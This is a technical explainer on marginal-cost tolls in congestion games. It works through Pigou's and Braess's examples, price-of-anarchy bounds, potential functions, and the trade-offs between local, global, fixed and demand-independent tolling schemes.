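# Marginal-Cost Tolls in Congestion Games: Designing Local Charges That Make Selfish Equilibria More Efficient

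## The game and the loss a toll is meant to remove

A congestion game is a mathematical model of players who share resources that get slower or more expensive as more players use them. The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced it in 1973. Road traffic is the standard example, but the model also covers data on a network and jobs waiting for machines. Each player considers only their own cost and ignores the delay they cause others, so the outcome can be worse for the group than one a coordinator could have imposed. Charging players a toll for using a resource is one way to close that gap without dictating their choices. A marginal-cost toll equals the extra cost that a player's use of the resource imposes on its other users.

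### The model

Every congestion game has a set of resources and a set of players. Each player has a list of permitted choices, and each choice is a bundle of resources. For a commuter, a choice is the stretches of road that together lead from home to work. The load on a resource is its total use, and the resource's cost function ℓ(x) gives the delay each user suffers when the load is x. A player's cost is the sum of the delays on the resources they chose, and the social cost is the sum of all players' costs. An equilibrium is a state in which no player can lower their own cost by switching alone.

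The symbols depend on how large the players are. In an atomic game there are finitely many, and each adds a noticeable amount to the load. In notation close to that of Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, player i picks a set of resources aᵢ, the allocation a lists everyone's picks, and xₑ is the number of players whose pick includes resource e. Then

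Cᵢ(a) = Σ ℓₑ(xₑ), summed over the resources e in aᵢ,

SC(a) = Σₑ xₑ ℓₑ(xₑ).

The second line sums the players' costs by resource. The allocation is an equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative a′ᵢ, Cᵢ(a) ≤ Cᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ), where a₋ᵢ denotes the other players' unchanged choices. A player who moves onto a new resource raises its load by one, so its cost to them would be ℓₑ(xₑ + 1), not ℓₑ(xₑ), and this extra unit causes much of the difficulty with atomic games.

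In a nonatomic game the players form a continuum, like drivers in a large city at rush hour, and no single player affects any load. *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) describes the outcome as a flow, the amount of traffic on each route. The load xₑ is the total flow on routes that include e, and the formula for social cost stays the same. In equilibrium, every route that carries traffic costs no more than any other route open to the same travellers. Transport researchers call this a Wardrop equilibrium, after J. G. Wardrop, who formulated it in the 1950s.

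A player who faces a toll τₑ on each resource minimises the sum of ℓₑ(xₑ) + τₑ(xₑ) over the resources they choose, while the social cost excludes tolls. Most of the literature follows this convention, including *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (Paccagnan and Gairing, 2021).

### Pigou's two roads

The smallest example of the loss goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. In the version given in Roughgarden's *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (2007), two roads join the same origin and destination, and one unit of traffic, made up of very many drivers, must travel between them. Road 1 is short but jams easily, with ℓ₁(x) = x. Road 2 is long but never jams, so ℓ₂(x) = 1.

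Road 1 takes 1 unit of time with everybody on it and less if anyone stays away, so no driver has a reason to take road 2. All the traffic ends up on road 1, and the social cost is 1 × 1 = 1.

Suppose instead that a planner sends a share x of the drivers along road 1 and the rest along road 2. The social cost is

SC(x) = x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1.

Its derivative, 2x − 1, is zero at x = 1/2, where the social cost is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. The social cost at equilibrium is 1, which is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3 times this minimum. The even split makes no driver's trip longer than at equilibrium: drivers on road 2 still take 1 unit of time, and drivers on road 1 take half that. But the split is not stable without intervention, because drivers on road 2 will switch to road 1, which is twice as fast.

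The waste from selfish driving depends on how sharply the cost of road 1 rises with traffic. If its cost function is changed to x⁴, a power that transport planners often use, the equilibrium cost is still 1 because everyone still takes road 1. The best plan sends about 67 per cent of drivers on road 1 and has a cost of about 0.465, so the ratio is roughly 2.15. The ratio grows without limit as the power increases.

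### The cost a driver does not count

A driver who joins road 1 has two effects on the total and feels only one of them. Add a sliver of traffic to a road with load x. The newcomers each bear the delay ℓ(x). They also slow down the x units of traffic already there, at a rate of ℓ′(x) for each unit, so the total delay on the road rises at the rate

d/dx [x ℓ(x)] = ℓ(x) + x ℓ′(x).

The second term, x ℓ′(x), is the congestion externality, the cost that a person's decision imposes on others. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) shows that essentially the only difference between an equilibrium and an optimal flow is that the equilibrium does not account for this term.

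On Pigou's road 1 the externality is x · 1 = x. When all the traffic uses that road, a driver experiences a delay of 1 but adds 2 to the total delay. The same driver would also experience a delay of 1 on road 2, but would add only that 1 to the total. Moving drivers to road 2 therefore reduces the total delay until 2x = 1, which is the even split again. A marginal-cost toll charges each driver the externality, x ℓ′(x).

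The same omission causes a stranger result, which Dietrich Braess found in 1968. Two routes connect a start to a finish, and each has one stretch that takes time x and one that always takes 1. One unit of traffic splits evenly, and every trip takes 3/2. Adding a link with no travel time between the midpoints lets a driver use both x stretches and skip both flat ones. The new route is never worse for a driver than the old ones, so all drivers take it. Each x stretch then carries all the traffic, and every trip takes 2, which is longer than before the link was added. The best flow leaves the link unused, with trips still taking 3/2, so the ratio is 4/3 here too.

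### What selfish players minimise instead

Although selfish players do not in general minimise social cost, there is a function that they do push downwards. Rosenthal found it for atomic games. For each resource, add up the cost function at every load from 1 to the present one, then add up the resources:

Φ(a) = Σₑ [ℓₑ(1) + ℓₑ(2) + … + ℓₑ(xₑ)].

We can picture Φ by letting the users of each resource arrive one by one and adding up the delay at each arrival. Suppose a player switches from resource e to resource g. The sum for e loses its last term, ℓₑ(xₑ), which is the player's old delay, and the sum for g gains ℓ_g(x_g + 1), which is the new one. The change in Φ therefore equals the change in that player's own delay, and a function with this property is called a potential function. An allocation with the lowest Φ must be an equilibrium, so every such game has one. If players keep making switches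 that help themselves, one at a time, they must eventually stop, because each switch lowers Φ and there are only finitely many allocations.

For nonatomic players the sum turns into an integral, Φ = Σₑ ∫ ℓₑ(t) dt, taken from 0 to xₑ. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten had already shown in 1956 that the equilibria are precisely the flows that minimise it. In Pigou's example it is x²/2 + (1 − x), to be compared with a social cost of x² + (1 − x):

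| Share on road 1 | Social cost | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.813 | 0.781 |
| 1/2 | **0.75** | 0.625 |
| 3/4 | 0.813 | 0.531 |
| 1 | 1 | **0.5** |

Both columns fall up to the halfway point. After that, the social cost rises back to its starting value, while the potential keeps falling until road 1 is full. The potential has x²/2 where the social cost has x² because it counts each driver's delay on arrival and leaves out the delay that later arrivals add. Selfish play therefore minimises a total that omits part of the congestion.

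With affine cost functions, those of the form ax + b with a and b nonnegative, the potential is always at least half the social cost. Roughgarden and Tardos use this to bound the social cost at equilibrium. It is at most twice the potential there, the potential is no higher at equilibrium than at the optimum, and the potential at the optimum is no higher than the social cost there. The social cost at equilibrium is therefore at most twice the optimal social cost, though the exact bound is lower.

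### Measuring the loss

The usual measure of the loss is the price of anarchy, which Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed in 1999. It is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost, for the game in a class where this ratio is largest. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. It is the relevant measure if someone can suggest a starting point to the players but cannot hold them to anything against their interest. Both ratios are at least 1, and a value of 1 means no loss.

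In nonatomic games, the price of anarchy and the price of stability are equal because the potential is convex and all its minima have the same social cost. For affine cost functions, their worst-case value is exactly 4/3. Pigou's two-road network reaches this bound, and no network exceeds it, however large it is or however many origins and destinations it has.

Roughgarden and Tardos prove this by halving the load on every road at equilibrium. Let C be the equilibrium's social cost. On a road with delay ax + b, adding traffic raises the total cost at the rate 2ax + b, and at half the load that rate equals ax + b, the original equilibrium delay. The halved flow is the best way to carry half the traffic, because the routes in use all have the same marginal cost and no other route has a lower one. It costs at least C/4. Any plan that carries the full traffic costs at least C/2 more, because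 the marginal cost of the added traffic is at least the equilibrium delay. The optimum therefore costs at least 3C/4. Both bounds are exact in Pigou's example, where the first half of the drivers contributes 1/4 and the second half adds 1/2.

Atomic players can do much worse. Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein (2005), in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*, proved that the price of anarchy is exactly 5/2 with affine costs and players of equal size. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias independently proved the same result. Four players on a triangle of one-way roads with corners u, v and w are enough to reach this ratio. The roads from u to v, u to w, v to w and w to v each cost x, and the roads back to u are free. Each player can go direct or detour through the third corner.

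| Trip | Cost if all go direct | Cost if all detour | Cost of going direct while the others detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| u to v | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| u to w | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| v to w | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| w to v | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **4** | **10** | |

The total is 4 if everyone goes direct and 10 if everyone detours. In both cases nobody gains by moving, as the last two columns show, so both are equilibria. The second total is 5/2 times the first.

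The upper bound comes from the same comparison. At an equilibrium with loads x, no player gains by switching to their route in the optimum, where the loads are y. Summing over the players bounds the equilibrium cost by terms of the form y(x + 1). For whole numbers, y(x + 1) is at most x²/3 + 5y²/3. The equilibrium cost is therefore at most one third of itself plus five thirds of the optimal cost, so the ratio of the two is at most 5/2. For players of unequal size the inequality fails, and Awerbuch and colleagues show that the ratio rises to about 2.618.

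### Why atomic games have good and bad equilibria

The potential of the triangle game is 4 when all go direct and 8 when all detour. No single switch from the all-detour state lowers the potential, so players who move only when they gain will stay there. They can leave one at a time if one player first makes a switch that brings no gain. Once the player going from u to v takes the direct road, at the same cost of 3, the player going from u to w gains by going direct (2 instead of 4), and then so do the other two (1 instead of 2). Atomic players can get stuck because they move in whole units, and a player's own arrival can raise the cost of the better road enough to remove the gain. Nonatomic traffic cannot get stuck, because a small amount of it can always start to move and the potential slopes down towards the minimum.

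*Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (Sakos, 2025) gives an atomic version of Pigou's example that shows a mild form of the effect. There are n drivers, and the delay is x on road 1 when x drivers use it and always n on road 2. With four drivers, everyone taking road 1 is an equilibrium with social cost 16. Three drivers on road 1 and one on road 2 is also an equilibrium, with social cost 9 + 4 = 13, because the driver on road 2 would face a delay of 4 on either road. The optimum puts two drivers on each road, for a social cost of 4 + 8 = 12. The social cost is therefore 4/3 of the optimum in the worst equilibrium and 13/12 in the best.

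*Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games* (2017) gives a price of stability of about 1.577 over all atomic games with affine costs. Steering players to their best equilibrium would therefore remove much of the worst-case loss but not all of it. With steeper costs, the price of anarchy grows much faster for atomic players than for nonatomic ones. *A convergence analysis of the price of anarchy in atomic congestion games* (2020) collects bounds for polynomial costs of degree β, which grow like β/ln β for nonatomic players and like β to a power proportional to β for atomic players.

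It is unclear how seriously to take the figure of 5/2. Hill and colleagues prove that in any game that reaches the worst ratio for its class, with or without local tolls, every player is exactly indifferent between their equilibrium choice and their choice in the optimum. The triangle has this property. They infer that such equilibria are probably rare and that players who pick at random among options of equal cost would escape them. This is a fair point about the extreme case, but it is less reassuring about similar cases. Suppose that going direct also costs each player in the triangle a private fixed fee of 0.1. Now each player strictly prefers the detour when the others detour, so picking at random among ties no longer helps them escape the bad equilibrium. That equilibrium still costs 10 against an optimum of 4.4, a ratio of about 2.27.

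### What a designer has to settle first

The size of the players determines the scale of the loss and whether the equilibria a toll is meant to improve all have the same cost. It also affects whether the designer can find the minimum social cost, which is the target. Paccagnan and Gairing show that in atomic games with affine costs it is NP-hard to approximate this minimum within any factor below 2, so no efficient method can do it for every game unless P = NP. If atomic players differ in size, there may be no equilibrium in which each player uses a single route. Roughgarden gives an example with two players, one twice the size of the other.

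A road authority may know less than the planner in Pigou's example, who knew both cost functions and the total demand. It may have little more than a traffic counter on each road and an estimate of how traffic slows that road down. That is enough for a local toll scheme, but a global one also requires information about the network and where people are going.

Drivers may also value money differently. A charge that makes one driver take the long road may not affect another who is richer or in more of a hurry, yet a toll calculated in minutes has to be charged to both in money.

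The designer must also decide whether to count payments as a loss. Leaving them out of the social cost makes sense if the revenue is returned to the players or spent on something they value. Otherwise, a toll can split traffic evenly between Pigou's two roads yet leave drivers no better off than they were without it, counting what they pay.

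## Deriving the toll when each player is very small

A driver in a nonatomic game adds to other people's delay at the rate x ℓ′(x) on each road and ignores this when choosing a route. A toll of that amount makes the driver's own cost equal to the cost of the trip to everyone. Proving that drivers who face this toll will settle on the best plan requires a further argument, which depends on conditions that a real network may not meet.

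### From the optimum to the toll

In a tolled equilibrium, every route that carries traffic has the lowest value, among the routes open to the same travellers, of

Σ [ℓₑ(xₑ) + τₑ(xₑ)], summed over the roads e on the route.

The optimum satisfies a similar condition. Taking a sliver of traffic off a route lowers the total delay at the rate ℓₑ(xₑ) + xₑ ℓₑ′(xₑ), summed along that route, and putting it on another route raises the total at the corresponding rate there. If the social cost is at its minimum, no such move can save anything. Every route that carries traffic must therefore have the lowest value of

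Σ [ℓₑ(xₑ) + xₑ ℓₑ′(xₑ)].

The two conditions coincide if each road's toll is

τₑ(xₑ) = xₑ ℓₑ′(xₑ).

The toll excludes the delay ℓₑ(xₑ) because the driver already bears it. A road whose delay does not change with traffic gets no toll, however slow it is.

Pigou discussed the idea informally in 1920. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten first treated it mathematically in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (1955), which appeared as a book in 1956.

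### Why the tolled equilibrium is optimal

Without tolls, selfish drivers push down the potential, which adds up ∫ ℓₑ(t) dt over the roads. The toll changes what stands under the integral to ℓₑ(t) + t ℓₑ′(t), and this is the derivative of t ℓₑ(t). For each road, then,

∫ [ℓₑ(t) + t ℓₑ′(t)] dt = xₑ ℓₑ(xₑ), with t running from 0 to xₑ.

With the toll, the potential summed over all roads equals the social cost. In Pigou's example, the toll changes the potential from x²/2 + (1 − x) to x² + (1 − x), which is the total delay, so selfish drivers' choices now lower it.

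They could still get stuck somewhere above the lowest point. Convexity rules this out. Let x be the loads at a tolled equilibrium, let y be the loads under any other plan for the same trips, and write mₑ for ℓₑ(xₑ) + xₑ ℓₑ′(xₑ), the delay plus toll on road e at equilibrium. If the curve xℓ(x) is convex, it lies on or above each of its tangents, so

yₑ ℓₑ(yₑ) ≥ xₑ ℓₑ(xₑ) + mₑ (yₑ − xₑ).

We now sum this over all the roads. The sum of mₑ xₑ is the total delay and tolls that drivers bear at equilibrium. The sum of mₑ yₑ is what they would bear if they took the other plan's routes while every road kept its equilibrium delay and toll. At equilibrium, every driver takes a route that minimizes delay plus toll, so the second sum cannot be smaller than the first. The other plan's social cost is therefore at least as high as the equilibrium's. This holds for every plan, so the equilibrium is optimal.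 The argument works for any number of origins and destinations.

### Pigou's roads with the toll

The toll on Pigou's road 1 is x · 1 = x, and road 2 has no toll. A driver now compares a cost of 2x on road 1 with 1 on road 2. If three quarters of the drivers take road 1, each of them faces a cost of 3/2 and some will leave. If only a quarter take it, the cost is 1/2 and others will join. Traffic settles at an even split, where the toll is 1/2, and the social cost falls from 1 to 3/4.

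A fixed toll should equal the externality at the optimal load, not at the load observed without a toll. With no toll, all the traffic is on road 1 and the externality there is 1. If the designer charges a fixed toll of 1, road 1 costs x + 1, which is more than road 2 as soon as anyone uses it. Everyone then takes road 2, and the social cost is 1, the same as without a toll. The right fixed toll is 1/2, the externality at the optimum. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005) define the toll in this fixed form in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, which requires the designer to find the optimal loads first. A toll that varies with the load reaches the right level without that calculation.

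If road 1 has the steeper cost x⁴, the toll is x · 4x³ = 4x⁴, four times the delay. At the optimum, the delay on road 1 is 1/5 and the toll is 4/5. Tolls this large relative to the delay may meet political resistance. Ferguson, Brown and Marden note in *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games* (2021) that the guarantee of optimality holds only if the size of the toll is not limited. If the law capped the toll at the delay, the highest legal toll would leave about 84 per cent of drivers on road 1, and the social cost would be about 0.58 instead of the optimal 0.465.

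Ferguson and colleagues also work through a case with two origins. Half a unit of traffic leaves each origin for the same destination. The direct road has delay 4x² from one origin and 2x from the other. Either group can instead take a detour with a constant delay of 1. Without tolls, everyone goes direct and the social cost is 1. The marginal-cost tolls are 8x² and 2x. They reduce the loads on the direct roads to about 0.289 and 0.25, where the tolls are 2/3 and 1/2, and the social cost drops to the optimum of about 0.683.

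### Braess's network with the toll

In Braess's network, each of the two original routes has one stretch with delay x and one with delay 1, and the free link lets a driver use both x stretches. Suppose a share z of drivers takes this shortcut and the rest divide evenly between the original routes. Each x stretch then carries a load of (1 + z)/2.

| | Original route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | (3 + z)/2 | 1 + z |
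| Delay plus toll | 2 + z | 2 + 2z |

Without tolls, the shortcut is faster for every z below 1, so everyone ends up on it. The marginal-cost toll on each x stretch equals its load, (1 + z)/2, and the other three stretches have no toll. A driver on the shortcut pays the toll on both x stretches, which makes the shortcut more expensive than the other routes whenever anyone uses it. Drivers therefore leave it until z = 0. The social cost is 3/2 + z²/2, so it falls from 2 to 3/2.

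The free link carries no toll, even though using it caused the harm, because the harm occurs on the congested stretches at either end. Tolls on those stretches are enough to keep the link empty.

Other tolls can produce the same traffic. Cole and colleagues point out that a toll of 1/2 on the link alone would also keep drivers off it, so nobody would pay anything. Under the marginal-cost toll, each driver pays 1/2 on top of a delay of 3/2, for a total of 2, the same as without tolls. But a designer who looks at one stretch at a time cannot tell that the link is the right place for a toll.

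### When some players stay at home

So far the number of trips has been fixed. A toll also affects whether people travel at all, and the marginal-cost toll gives them the right incentive. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games as a Function of the Demand* (2019) states that, in networks with one origin and one destination, the minimum of the potential rises with demand at a rate equal to the equilibrium cost of a trip. With marginal-cost tolls, the potential is the social cost and the cost of a trip includes the toll, so delay plus toll equals the rate at which extra trips raise the lowest possible social cost. Someone who stays home because the trip is worth less to them than the delay plus the toll is therefore making the choice a planner would want.

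*Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (Su, Mehr and Sastry, 2026) gives an example with a single road whose delay equals x, the fraction of people who travel. The value people put on the trip, measured in units of delay, is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and staying at home is worth 0. The travellers are the people with values above 1 − x. Without a toll, people join until the last traveller's value equals the delay, so 1 − x = x and half of them travel.

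The total delay is no longer a sensible thing to minimise, since it would be lowest if nobody went anywhere. The planner instead maximises the value of the trips minus the delay:

W(x) = ∫ v dv − x · x = x − (3/2)x², with v running from 1 − x to 1.

Total welfare is highest at x = 1/3. The marginal-cost toll is x, so the last traveller's value must equal the travel cost plus the toll, or 2x. Solving 1 − x = 2x gives x = 1/3, the optimum.

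| | No toll | Marginal-cost toll |
|---|---|---|
| Share who travel | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Delay per trip | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Toll per trip | 0 | 1/3 |
| Value of trips minus delay | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| What travellers keep after paying the toll | 1/8 | 1/18 |

The total gain rises by a third, but most of the new total is the toll revenue of 1/9. Unless the travellers get that money back in some form, they are worse off as a group than before.

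The proof of optimality carries over, except that selfish travellers now maximise the value of the trips minus the potential. The toll again turns the potential into the total delay. Su and colleagues prove that the planner's problem stays convex when people choose among several destinations and value each one differently. In their example, nine units of people choose between two destinations with delays 6x + 33 and 4x. Without tolls, 0.5 units go to the first destination, where the delay is 36, and 8.5 go to the second, where it is 34. Marginal-cost tolls of 12 at the first destination and 28 at the second raise the amount going to the first to the optimal 2 units.

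A road with a hard limit on its load needs a charge on top of the marginal-cost toll. Su and colleagues return to the single road, give everyone a value between 2 and 3, and let at most half a unit of people through. At that limit, the delay and the marginal-cost toll are 1/2 each, so the trip costs 1 and everybody still wants to travel. A further fee of 3/2 raises the cost to 5/2, so only the half who value the trip most will go. The marginal-cost toll cannot do this alone because it depends on the slope of the delay curve, which does not reflect the limit.

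### What the designer has to check

The derivation treats each player's own effect on the load as negligible. A designer can check this assumption by finding the largest share of a road's traffic that any one decision-maker controls. A single commuter's share is negligible, but the share of a haulage firm that supplies a tenth of the traffic is not. For players who each add a whole unit of load, *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) shows that the corresponding toll keeps the best equilibrium optimal but can make the worst one worse.

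The designer must also convert the toll from delay into money. Brown and Marden show in *Social Coordination in Unknown Price-Sensitive Populations* that if all drivers share one known price sensitivity, dividing the toll by it is enough. Records from existing toll roads can help check whether drivers share the same sensitivity, because they show how much different groups will pay to save a minute.

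The formula requires separability, meaning that the delay on each road depends only on that road's own load. Junctions often break this condition. Suppose that traffic on road 2 has to give way to traffic from road 1, so that with a share x of the drivers on road 1 the delays are x on road 1 and 1/2 + x/2 on road 2. The social cost is 1/2 + x²/2, which reaches its minimum of 0.5 when nobody uses road 1. The formula sets a toll of x on road 1, and drivers settle where 2x = 1/2 + x/2. A third of them then use road 1, and the social cost is about 0.556. This is far below the untolled cost of 1 but still above the minimum, because the toll does not include the delay that drivers on road 1 cause on road 2. A designer can test for separability by comparing a road's delay at the same load when the neighbouring roads are busy and when they are quiet. If the delay differs, the costs are not separable.

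The toll depends on the cost function only through its slope, so a designer who knows a road's present delay precisely can still charge the wrong amount. The slope should be estimated from delays at two or more loads close to where tolled traffic is likely to settle, which may be well below today's load. A toll based on a moderately wrong slope can still help. On Pigou's road 1, using half or twice the true slope gives a social cost of about 0.778, compared with 0.75 for the correct toll and 1 for no toll. If the cost function is unknown, the designer has to learn it from observed traffic.

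### When total delay is not convex

The proof of optimality also requires xℓ(x) to be convex, which means that the marginal cost ℓ(x) + x ℓ′(x) never falls as the load rises. This holds for every smooth cost function that gets steeper with load and for some that flatten gently, such as log(1 + x), but not for functions that rise and then level off abruptly.

Two identical roads, each with delay ℓ(x) = min(x, 1/4), share one unit of traffic. The delay on a road equals its load x until x reaches 1/4, then stays at 1/4, as it might if staff opened another lane whenever the wait reached fifteen minutes. On the rising part, the toll is x, so a driver bears 2x in delay and toll combined. On the flat part, the slope and therefore the toll are zero, so a driver bears only the delay of 1/4. The marginal cost therefore drops from 1/2 to 1/4 where the curve levels off.

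If the traffic splits evenly, both roads are on the flat part. Nobody pays a toll, both roads cost 1/4 and no driver gains by moving, so this is a tolled equilibrium with a social cost of 0.25. Loads of 7/8 and 1/8 do better:

7/8 · 1/4 + 1/8 · 1/8 = 15/64, or about 0.234.

This is the optimum and also a tolled equilibrium, because the quiet road has a delay of 1/8 and a toll of 1/8, which add up to the 1/4 that drivers bear on the busy road. The toll has therefore created a good equilibrium without removing the bad one. Small shifts of traffic away from the even split do not change the social cost, so drivers have no incentive to move towards the better arrangement.

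A designer with a formula for the delay can check that 2ℓ′(x) + xℓ″(x), the second derivative of xℓ(x), is never negative. A designer with only traffic counts can compute the total delay at evenly spaced loads and see whether the increases ever shrink. In this example, the total delay at loads of 1/8, 1/4 and 3/8 is 1/64, 4/64 and 6/64. Starting from zero load, the increases are 1/64, 3/64 and 2/64. The last increase is smaller than the one before it, so xℓ(x) is not convex. The check only has to cover loads that the total demand could put on the road.

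No formula that sets each road's toll from only its own cost function and load will help here. Any such formula gives two identical roads the same toll when their loads are equal, so the even split remains an equilibrium. A fixed toll of 1/8 on just one of the roads makes the optimum the only equilibrium, because drivers use that road only until its delay reaches 1/8. But to set this toll, the designer has to know that the other road exists and treat two identical roads differently.

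## Choosing what information the toll may use

A toll of 1/8 on one of two identical roads solved the last example, but no rule that uses information about only one road at a time can produce that toll. The designer therefore has to make three decisions that are easy to confuse: whether the rule for each road's toll may use information about the whole game or only that road, whether the toll may vary with current traffic, and whether it may differ between drivers.

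### Local, global, fixed and load-dependent tolls

*Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* defines a tolling scheme as a map T that takes a game and a resource e and returns the toll τₑ, which is itself a function of the load on e. The scheme is local if

τₑ = T(ℓₑ),

so that the resource's own cost function is the only input. It is global if it uses anything else about the game, such as the other cost functions, the layout of the network or the players' origins and destinations. Ferguson and colleagues call local schemes "network-agnostic" and global ones "network-aware". The designer of a local scheme may still choose T with a class of games in mind. A formula that works only for affine costs is local as long as each road's toll depends on that road alone.

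A fixed toll is the same at every load, while a load-dependent toll varies with the load. The marginal-cost toll xℓ′(x) is local and load-dependent.

| Scheme | What the designer must know | What the toll follows in use | Same for all drivers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal-cost toll | Each road's own cost function | The road's load | Yes |
| Fixed toll set at the optimum | All cost functions, the network and the demand | Nothing | Yes |
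| Payment of b/2 to drivers on roads with delay ax + b | Each road's own b | Nothing | Yes |
| Marginal-cost toll divided by each driver's price sensitivity | Each road's own cost function and each driver's sensitivity | The road's load | No |

Brown and Marden discuss the personal prices in the last row in *Studies on Robust Social Influence Mechanisms*. These would give every driver the right incentive, but the designer would have to know each driver's sensitivity and set each charge to match. A toll may also need to differ between vehicles, for example if a lorry slows other traffic more than a car does. If all drivers cause the same delay and weigh money against time in the same way, one price per road is enough.

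### Why fixed tolls usually need global information

The right fixed toll on a road is the externality at the road's optimal load. That load depends on the demand and on every other road drivers could take, so the toll can't be computed from local information alone, even though its formula looks local.

Brown and Marden show this by changing the delay on Pigou's road 2 from 1 to b. The optimal load on road 1 and the right fixed toll there both become b/2, even though road 1 has not changed. If b is 1/2 and the designer leaves the toll at its old value of 1/2, everyone takes road 2. The social cost is then 0.5, the same as with no toll, while the optimum is 0.4375. The marginal-cost toll reaches the optimum without revision, because drivers settle where 2x = 1/2.

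A change in demand can do more damage. Suppose road 1 has delay x² and road 2 has delay x. At a demand of 2.5, the optimum puts 1 unit on road 1 and 1.5 on road 2, where both marginal costs are 3. The delays are 1 and 1.5, so a fixed toll of 0.5 on road 1 makes drivers indifferent between the roads at this split. At a demand of 0.4, the delay on road 2 is at most 0.4 even with everyone on it, while road 1 costs at least 0.5 because of the toll, so everyone takes road 2.

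| Social cost | Demand 2.5 | Demand 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No toll | 3.354 | 0.0375 |
| Fixed toll of 0.5 on road 1 | 3.25 | 0.16 |
| Marginal-cost tolls (the optimum) | 3.25 | 0.0363 |

The fixed toll reduces total delay by about 3 per cent at the demand it was designed for, but more than quadruples it on a quiet day. It is worse than no toll at any demand below about 1.49. Marginal-cost tolls avoid this problem because they fall as the roads empty. The load on a road depends on the demand and the state of the other roads, so a toll based on load adjusts to changes the designer did not foresee.

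Brown and Marden find the same weakness in Braess's network, where they put a fixed toll of 1 on the free link. The toll keeps drivers off the link, which is optimal when demand is 1. When demand is 0.1, average travel time is lowest if everyone uses the link, and each trip then takes 0.2. With the toll, drivers still avoid the link and each trip takes 1.05. The ratio of equilibrium travel time to the lowest possible average grows without limit under this toll as demand approaches zero, whereas without tolls it never exceeds 4/3.

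Brown and Marden prove that zero is the only fixed, nonnegative toll that depends only on each road's own cost function and never does harm. Their proof starts with roads whose delay is a multiple of xᵈ. Traffic on two such roads side by side already splits optimally without tolls, so any difference between their tolls does harm, and all roads of this kind must have the same toll. Traffic also splits optimally without tolls when two identical stretches laid end to end run beside a single road with twice the delay of one stretch. The tolls on the two stretches must therefore add up to the toll on the single road. All three tolls are equal, so they must be zero.

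To cover any other cost function, Brown and Marden put a road with that function next to a second road with delay αxᵈ. They choose α and d so that traffic splits evenly without tolls but an extra driver adds more delay on the second road. By the first part of the proof, the second road has no toll, so any toll on the first road shifts drivers to the second, where they add more delay.

### A fixed payment that needs only local information

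The proof leaves open the possibility of paying drivers, since a payment on the original road would draw traffic away from the steeper one. For affine costs, a very simple payment works. On every road with delay ax + b, give each driver an amount worth b/2. The driver's cost is then

ax + b − b/2 = ½ (2ax + b).

The expression in brackets is the delay plus the marginal-cost toll. Halving this sum on every road does not change which route has the lowest total, so drivers make the same choices as under the marginal-cost toll and reach the optimum at every level of demand. Ferguson and colleagues state the general principle that multiplying delay plus toll by the same positive number on every road leaves the equilibria unchanged.

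On Pigou's roads, drivers on road 2 receive 1/2 and drivers on road 1 receive nothing. Road 1 fills up to a load of 1/2 and any further drivers take road 2, which is optimal at any level of demand. The designer needs to know only b, the travel time on the empty road, and not the slope a, the current load or the demand. The formula assumes that costs are affine and that drivers are very small and value money equally.

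Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini (2017), in *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls*, determine how far this extends. They call a set of fixed tolls demand-independent and optimal if every tolled equilibrium is optimal at every level of demand between every origin and destination. Such tolls exist on any network where the delay on each road has the form

ℓₑ(x) = tₑ + aₑ x^β,

with the same exponent β on all roads. The quantities tₑ and aₑ may differ from road to road. The toll

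τₑ = −β tₑ/(β + 1)

is always a solution. It reduces the driver's cost to tₑ/(β + 1) + aₑ x^β, which is the marginal cost tₑ + (β + 1)aₑ x^β divided by β + 1. With β = 1 this is the payment of b/2.

The US Bureau of Public Roads recommends cost functions of this form. With the usual exponent of 4, the payment is four fifths of the empty-road travel time. A driver whose trip would take 30 minutes on empty roads would receive the monetary value of 24 minutes, which few authorities could afford to pay on every trip.

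Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues also prove a converse. For any other cost function c that is smooth and strictly increasing and whose total delay xc(x) is strictly convex, there is a constant t such that two parallel roads with delays c(x) and c(x) + t have no demand-independent optimal toll. Two parallel roads whose delays have different exponents, such as x² and x, also have no such toll. In this example, the toll on road 1 must exceed the toll on road 2 by half of road 1's delay at the optimum. This difference is 0.5 at a demand of 2.5 and only about 0.04 at a demand of 0.4, so no fixed tolls are optimal at both demands.

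### Turning the payments into charges

A designer who knows the network can often replace the payments with ordinary charges. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues show that the sum of τₑ + β tₑ/(β + 1) along a route must be the same for all routes that connect the same two places and that the optimum uses at some demand. On Pigou's roads, either a charge of 1/2 on road 1 or a payment of 1/2 on road 2 satisfies this condition. The charge stays fixed as demand changes, but it is global because its size depends on the delay on road 2.

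A designer who knows the demand still needs this condition. Suppose a designer expects a demand of 1/4 on Pigou's roads and sets the toll on road 1 to the externality at that load, 1/4. The toll does no harm at the expected demand, since everyone still takes road 1, which is optimal. If the demand turns out to be 1, three quarters of the drivers take road 1 and the social cost is 0.8125, above the optimal 0.75. A toll of 1/2 would produce the optimal split at both demands.

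In Braess's network, the toll of 1/2 on the free link satisfies the condition, so it is optimal at every demand. The introduction to *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* gives this toll as 1, but the theorem requires 1/2, and Brown and Marden's example shows how a toll of 1 fails.

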